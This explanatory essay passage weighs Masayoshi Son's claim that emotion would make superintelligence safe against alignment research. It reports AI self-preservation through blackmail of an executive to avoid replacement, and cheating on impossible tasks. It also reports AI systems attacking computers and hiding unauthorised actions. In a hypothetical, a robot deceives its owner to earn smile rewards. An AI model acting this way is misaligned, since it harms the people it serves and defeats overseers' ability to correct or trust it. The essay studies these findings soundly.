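A year later, in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) again wrote that superintelligence needs something besides intelligence, but now he asked for "wisdom" and for ASI that operates "in harmony with human reason and morality". He did not mention emotion, empathy, compassion or kindness, or repeat his warning about AI that lacks them. He called ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". His standing message on the company's website, SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO*, still had the same wording in November 2026.

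Son may only have changed his vocabulary. In 2023 he said that an emotion engine would supply reason, so "reason" and "emotion" are closer in meaning for him than they look in English. His not mentioning emotion is also weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he left it out of his 2024 letter on the same day he told shareholders that ASI would have it.

On the other hand, the 2024 letter did not discuss what ASI needs besides intelligence. The 2026 letter does, in a passage that serves the same purpose as the one about compassion a year earlier, so Son or his staff had to choose different words for it. In Japanese he has used *chie* for the ability to reason from what one knows and *eichi* for the accumulated wisdom of humanity, and neither word implies kindness. In his 2010 scheme, wisdom was the brain's algorithm and served goals that came from emotion. Wisdom of that sort could not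 replace emotion, because it would serve a cruel goal equally well.

In 2023 Son wanted AI to have reason of its own, whereas in 2026 he wanted ASI to act in harmony with human reason and morality. This is a less demanding requirement than compassion, because a machine could meet it without caring about anyone. It is also closer to what engineers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend.

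The word "tool" is harder to reconcile with Son's insistence three years earlier that AI must not remain a mere tool, since bad people would then misuse it. Adding "colleague" and "partner" softens the contradiction, but a colleague can refuse a request, whereas a tool does what its user wants. Son did not say which ASI should be when its user wants something wrong.

Son probably still expects superintelligence to have emotions, because he has argued for it since 2010 and has not retracted it. He now asks for something different and weaker from ASI when he speaks to investors.

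### In the wrong hands

In the 2026 letter, Son wrote that humanity will become richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way". For years, alongside his point about emotion, he had said that the outcome depends on how people use AI, usually by comparing it to cars. He told shareholders in 2023 that cars made societies rich, but only with speed limits, traffic lights and laws against drunk driving. He wanted similar rules for AI and opposed stopping its development.

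He used the comparison again on 29 October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative, an investor conference in Riyadh. He repeated that ASI would be 10,000 times more advanced than human intelligence and would arrive by 2035, according to Bloomberg's *Softbank's Son Says Nvidia Is Undervalued as Super AI Looms* (2024). The interviewer, Richard Quest of CNN, asked how anyone could stop people who want to build harmful AI. According to the translated text in Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024), Son replied that about 1% of people are bad, but that they could not afford a malicious superintelligence, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He put the total investment needed for ASI at $9 trillion, with 200 million chips and 400 gigawatts of power.

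High costs would keep a lone criminal or a small terrorist group from building ASI, but not a hostile government. They also would not stop someone from stealing a copy of a finished system or renting one. Son also overlooks the risk from companies that can afford to build ASI, though having the money does not show that their intentions are good.

He spoke about the danger again in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, warning of superintelligence in the wrong hands and discussing cooperation between countries. This view is more realistic than the one he gave in Riyadh, because governments have the money. In both cities he described a threat that came from people, and his remedies were rules and agreements. Kind emotions in the machine would not address that threat unless the machine could also refuse its owner, as he had proposed in 2023.

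### From companions to workers

When he launched Pepper, Son said the world already had factory robots and needed love. By 2023 he was describing robots with ten or a hundred legs, robots that fly or swim, and robots that design and build other robots. In 2024 he told shareholders that "smart robots" connected to artificial superintelligence would manufacture goods, clean streets, do shopping and laundry, and construct buildings. Because older factory robots have no brain, he compared them to mobile phones from before smartphones.

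Son's patents moved in the same direction. He said he had filed 1,008 applications in just over a year from October 2022, or about three a day. A shareholder who had looked through the roughly 150 published by June 2024 told him that most concerned self-driving vehicles and factory robots.

In 2026 Son based his case for robots on labour. In the letter he assigned them to dangerous places, such as space, deep water and disaster sites, and to physically hard jobs in manufacturing, construction and agriculture. At the shareholders' meeting that June, he talked about labour shortages in Japan's ageing society and farmers who cannot find successors, as quoted in Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. In 2010 he had presented the same ageing population as a problem of loneliness, with slides that counted the elderly people who lived alone. He was partly returning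 to an earlier idea in 2026, since his 2010 speech had also listed disaster relief and housework among the jobs for robots.

SoftBank's investments followed the same course, going to companies whose robots are bought to weld, lift or drive. Estimating whether an owner is sad is of little use in such work. In October 2025 SoftBank announced that it would buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company that is one of the leading makers of industrial robots. Constellation Research wrote in June 2026 that SoftBank already owned the business, but Son's letter of the same month put the expected completion in late 2026. SoftBank was also the largest shareholder in Wayve, a British self-driving company, in 2024, and had kept a fifth of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics after selling the rest.

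Son still believed in artificial companions, but he came to expect them mainly in software. In 2024 a 22-year-old shareholder asked him how to prepare for ASI. Son told him that everyone would have several superintelligent agents, each of them a mentor, partner or friend, with robots as partners in the physical world. He already used ChatGPT somewhat like this, asking it to play several brilliant scientists and have them debate a problem until they agreed. He found this more entertaining than arguing with his staff.

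## Would emotions make a superintelligence safe?

Son's 2010 scheme treats emotion as the brain's goal, so giving a machine love means giving it a goal, roughly that people should do well. Engineers who work on alignment already want to give machines good goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the task as controlling an advanced AI's motivations well enough that it does not go rogue even when it could do so successfully. Son has picked a sensible goal, but his proposal restates the alignment problem because he has not explained how to put that goal into a machine or check that it is there.

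### A robot that likes smiles

An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. A company wants its household robot to be kind. It has no instrument that measures how well someone's life is going, so it fits a camera that detects smiles and rewards the robot for each one. The robot's owner, an elderly woman, has fallen behind with her bills. The robot can spend the afternoon sorting them out with her, or it can tell her that they are all paid, in which case she will owe late fees. Suppose that one could count the real benefit to her in units:

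| Option | Real benefit | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the bills | 5 | 3 |
| Trick her | −1 | 4 |

The robot tricks her, because 4 is more than 3. Like the AI car in Son's slides, it does exactly what its reward favours.

Suppose the company now gives the robot a joy at smiles that makes each one count ten times as much. Helping her scores 30 and tricking her scores 40, so the robot still tricks her, because a stronger emotion does not help if it is attached to the wrong thing.

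Caring about the real benefit does help. If the robot's score is the number of smiles plus *w* times the real benefit, helping scores 3 + 5*w* and tricking scores 4 − *w*, so the robot helps whenever *w* is more than 1/6. This is encouraging for Son, since even a little genuine care changes the robot's choice.

However, the amount of care a robot needs depends on which tricks it can think of. A more intelligent robot might find a deception that does the same harm but produces 40 smiles. It would then need a *w* above 37/6, or about 6.2, to stay honest. A robot with a *w* of 1 would be kind only until it became clever enough to find such a deception. Son put love at the top of his pyramid, where it controls everything below, and a superintelligence would need its care to dominate in this way. But the company still cannot measure real benefit, so it cannot easily train the robot to care about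 that benefit or find out how large *w* is.

### Too intelligent to be cruel?

Son might answer that a machine clever enough to find such deceptions would also be clever enough to reject them. He assumes something similar in his 2025 letter, where he writes that he does not believe AI is "that foolish".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the opposite in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve a cruel goal as well as a kind one. The smile robot reasons correctly and can predict the late fees, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them.

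Some philosophers think this definition of intelligence leaves too much out. If there are moral truths, and if anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a superintelligence might become kind through reasoning alone. Bostrom anticipated this objection and replied that a machine could be superb at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths in a way that motivates it. Such a machine would be just as dangerous even if philosophers did not call it fully rational.

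A better reply for Son is that the thesis concerns what is possible, while he was predicting what is likely. Nobody picks an AI's goals at random, and a language model's abilities and manners may well develop together, since both come from human writing. There is some support for this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), where Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He considers it a close call whether he would prefer the idealised values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, or those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about future systems. The reply gives Son a reason for hope, but it does not justify telling shareholders that the matter is settled.

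### Knowing what people feel and minding it

Cognitive empathy alone would make the smile robot worse, because the better it reads its owner, the better it can find deceptions that make her smile. It might notice that she smiles most when someone mentions her late husband, and bring him up whenever she asks about money.

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues conclude that machines need affective empathy too. They argue that research on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour by concentrating on recognising and performing emotion. USC Dornsife, where co-authors Antonio Damasio and Jonas Kaplan work, adds that human sociopaths are at least restrained by fear of what might happen to themselves, while an AI is not.

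Their remedy begins with making the machine vulnerable. Like a body, it would have to keep internal conditions such as charge, temperature and physical integrity within limits. WAMOEBA-2's battery score in the 1990s was a crude version of this. The machine would learn what harms and helps it, and use that knowledge to understand the condition of others. Someone else's distress would then make its own state worse, giving it a reason to relieve that distress.

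*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024), tests the central idea in simulation. They trained simple agents to maintain their own well-being in three small environments. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state, which the researchers treat as cognitive empathy. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, as in affective empathy. The agents learned to help only in the second version. This is good evidence that being moved by another's distress can produce help, and that it has different effects from only knowing about the distress.

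But Yoshida and Man built the coupling in by hand, and it gave their agents direct access to a partner's true state. A robot in a home would have to infer its owner's condition from her face, voice and words, and it could learn to improve signs of well-being, such as her smile, without making her better off.

Sharing someone's distress also does not guarantee helping them when there is an easier way to stop feeling it. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson had volunteers watch a woman apparently receive electric shocks. Those who mainly felt distress tended to leave if leaving was easy, while those who mainly felt concern for her more often offered to take her place. A machine distressed by a patient's pain might likewise switch off its sensors or sedate the patient.

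Making a machine vulnerable also gives it a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off, because it must protect its own condition. In October 2026, Sina News quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as warning that people will be finished if a superintelligence's concern for itself ever outweighs its protection of them. Christov-Moore and colleagues want a machine's concern for others to develop from its fear for itself. Whether that works depends on which is stronger when the two conflict, and in people it is often the fear.

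### Experiments on language models

Researchers have made language models warmer, altered their emotion-like states and tried to improve their characters, but nobody can yet run these experiments on a superintelligence.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on real conversations in which each AI reply had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions. The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

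The researchers also trained three of the models to sound cold. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself was probably not the cause. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most kept their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The result resembles the smile robot's behaviour, since a model that sounds kind may tell a sad person what she wants to hear. It counts against performed warmth but is weak evidence about care, because the study defines warmth by how users perceive the replies. The published version dropped the word "empathetic" from the title of the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The tested models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may handle the trade-off better.

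Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and found the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios.

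Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost an inhibition. Moderate "anger" increased it too, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. In a separate test with impossible programming tasks, strengthening "desperate" led to more cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning remained composed.

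These experiments support Son's view that some emotion-like states can restrain a machine, but they also show that the effect depends heavily on the state. Calm and nervousness restrained the model, and neither appears in Son's pyramid. The vulnerability that Christov-Moore and colleagues want to build in could plausibly produce desperation, since the assistant blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced. And if a model can be desperate without sounding it, an on-screen display of emotions like Pepper's would be a poor guide to what a machine is about to do.

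Another group at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), tried to improve the model's character in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague, and at first it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do such things in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

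They got even better results by training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, yet a small set of them worked as well as 28 times as much test-like material. Misbehaviour was around 1%. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Learning why an action is wrong seems to carry over to new situations better than learning only to avoid it.

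The researchers also tried stories, because they suspected that the model had learned how an AI behaves partly from science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories described the AI's inner life, including how it handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether those descriptions mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

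This is the best evidence for the hopeful part of Son's view, because the researchers made a model behave better by teaching it a good character. But a superintelligence that resorted to blackmail in 19% of such situations, or even 1%, would be a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

Later experience at the same company was more discouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues' results show that character training can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's account suggests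 that developers cannot count on it.

That is a serious problem for Son, because developers cannot safely test the situation that matters most. They can give a model a fictional chance to blackmail an executive, but they cannot safely give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power to see whether it stays kind.

### A mother or a tool

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has come to a position much like Son's. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would fail because they would find ways around people's control. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he admitted he did not know how.

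Unlike Son, Hinton does not expect AI to become kind on its own. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on current systems: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owner (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). He also questioned whether a protective drive would last in a system that can rewrite its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*).

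A machine that cares about people would have a reason to preserve its care when it rewrites itself, which partly answers that worry. Similarly, a mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it because she would foresee that the child would suffer. Bostrom argues more generally that agents tend to protect their final goals. But this tendency does not prevent accidental changes, and it would equally protect a goal that is slightly wrong, such as the smile robot's love of smiles.

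The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. Babies influence their mothers, but mothers make nearly all the decisions, so people might be safe but have little say in their own lives. A mother also favors her own child and may harm strangers to protect it. Superintelligences devoted to their owners in that way could make conflicts between owners worse, and they would not resolve Son's own worry about superintelligence in the wrong hands.

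Some cognitive scientists reject the premise. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute over whether AI is a new kind of entity, as Hinton thinks, or a prediction tool. The answer matters less for safety than it might seem, because the smile robot could leave its owner with unpaid bills even if it were only a prediction tool.

A week after Hinton's talk in Las Vegas, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, published *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that developers could soon use existing methods to build AI that seems conscious, but that they should not. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he worried that many people would believe they are, grow attached to them, and campaign for their rights and even citizenship. He wanted AI that does not claim to suffer or to have feelings such as shame or jealousy. By that standard,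 SoftBank should not have given Pepper its tearful lights or advertised it as having emotions.

Hinton feared that a superintelligence might harm people, while Suleyman feared that people might believe a machine had feelings. One system could satisfy both if it gave great weight to human welfare and never claimed to feel anything. They disagree more deeply about control, because Suleyman wanted AI to keep serving people, while Hinton thinks that people will eventually be unable to make it do so. If Hinton is right about that, Suleyman's advice would reduce confusion about AI without making a superintelligence safe.

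### The machine's own suffering

If the machine felt its emotions, its welfare would matter too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. In his account, a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, has states that are bad for it, and cannot distance itself from them. Christov-Moore and colleagues would deliberately build in something like the sense of self and the bad states. If consciousness came with them, a superintelligence that shared the distress of everyone it served might suffer on an enormous scale, and its owners could multiply that suffering by copying it.

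Son's argument does not depend on felt emotion, so developers could try to build a superintelligence that is kind without feeling emotions. But they would have no accepted test for whether they had succeeded.
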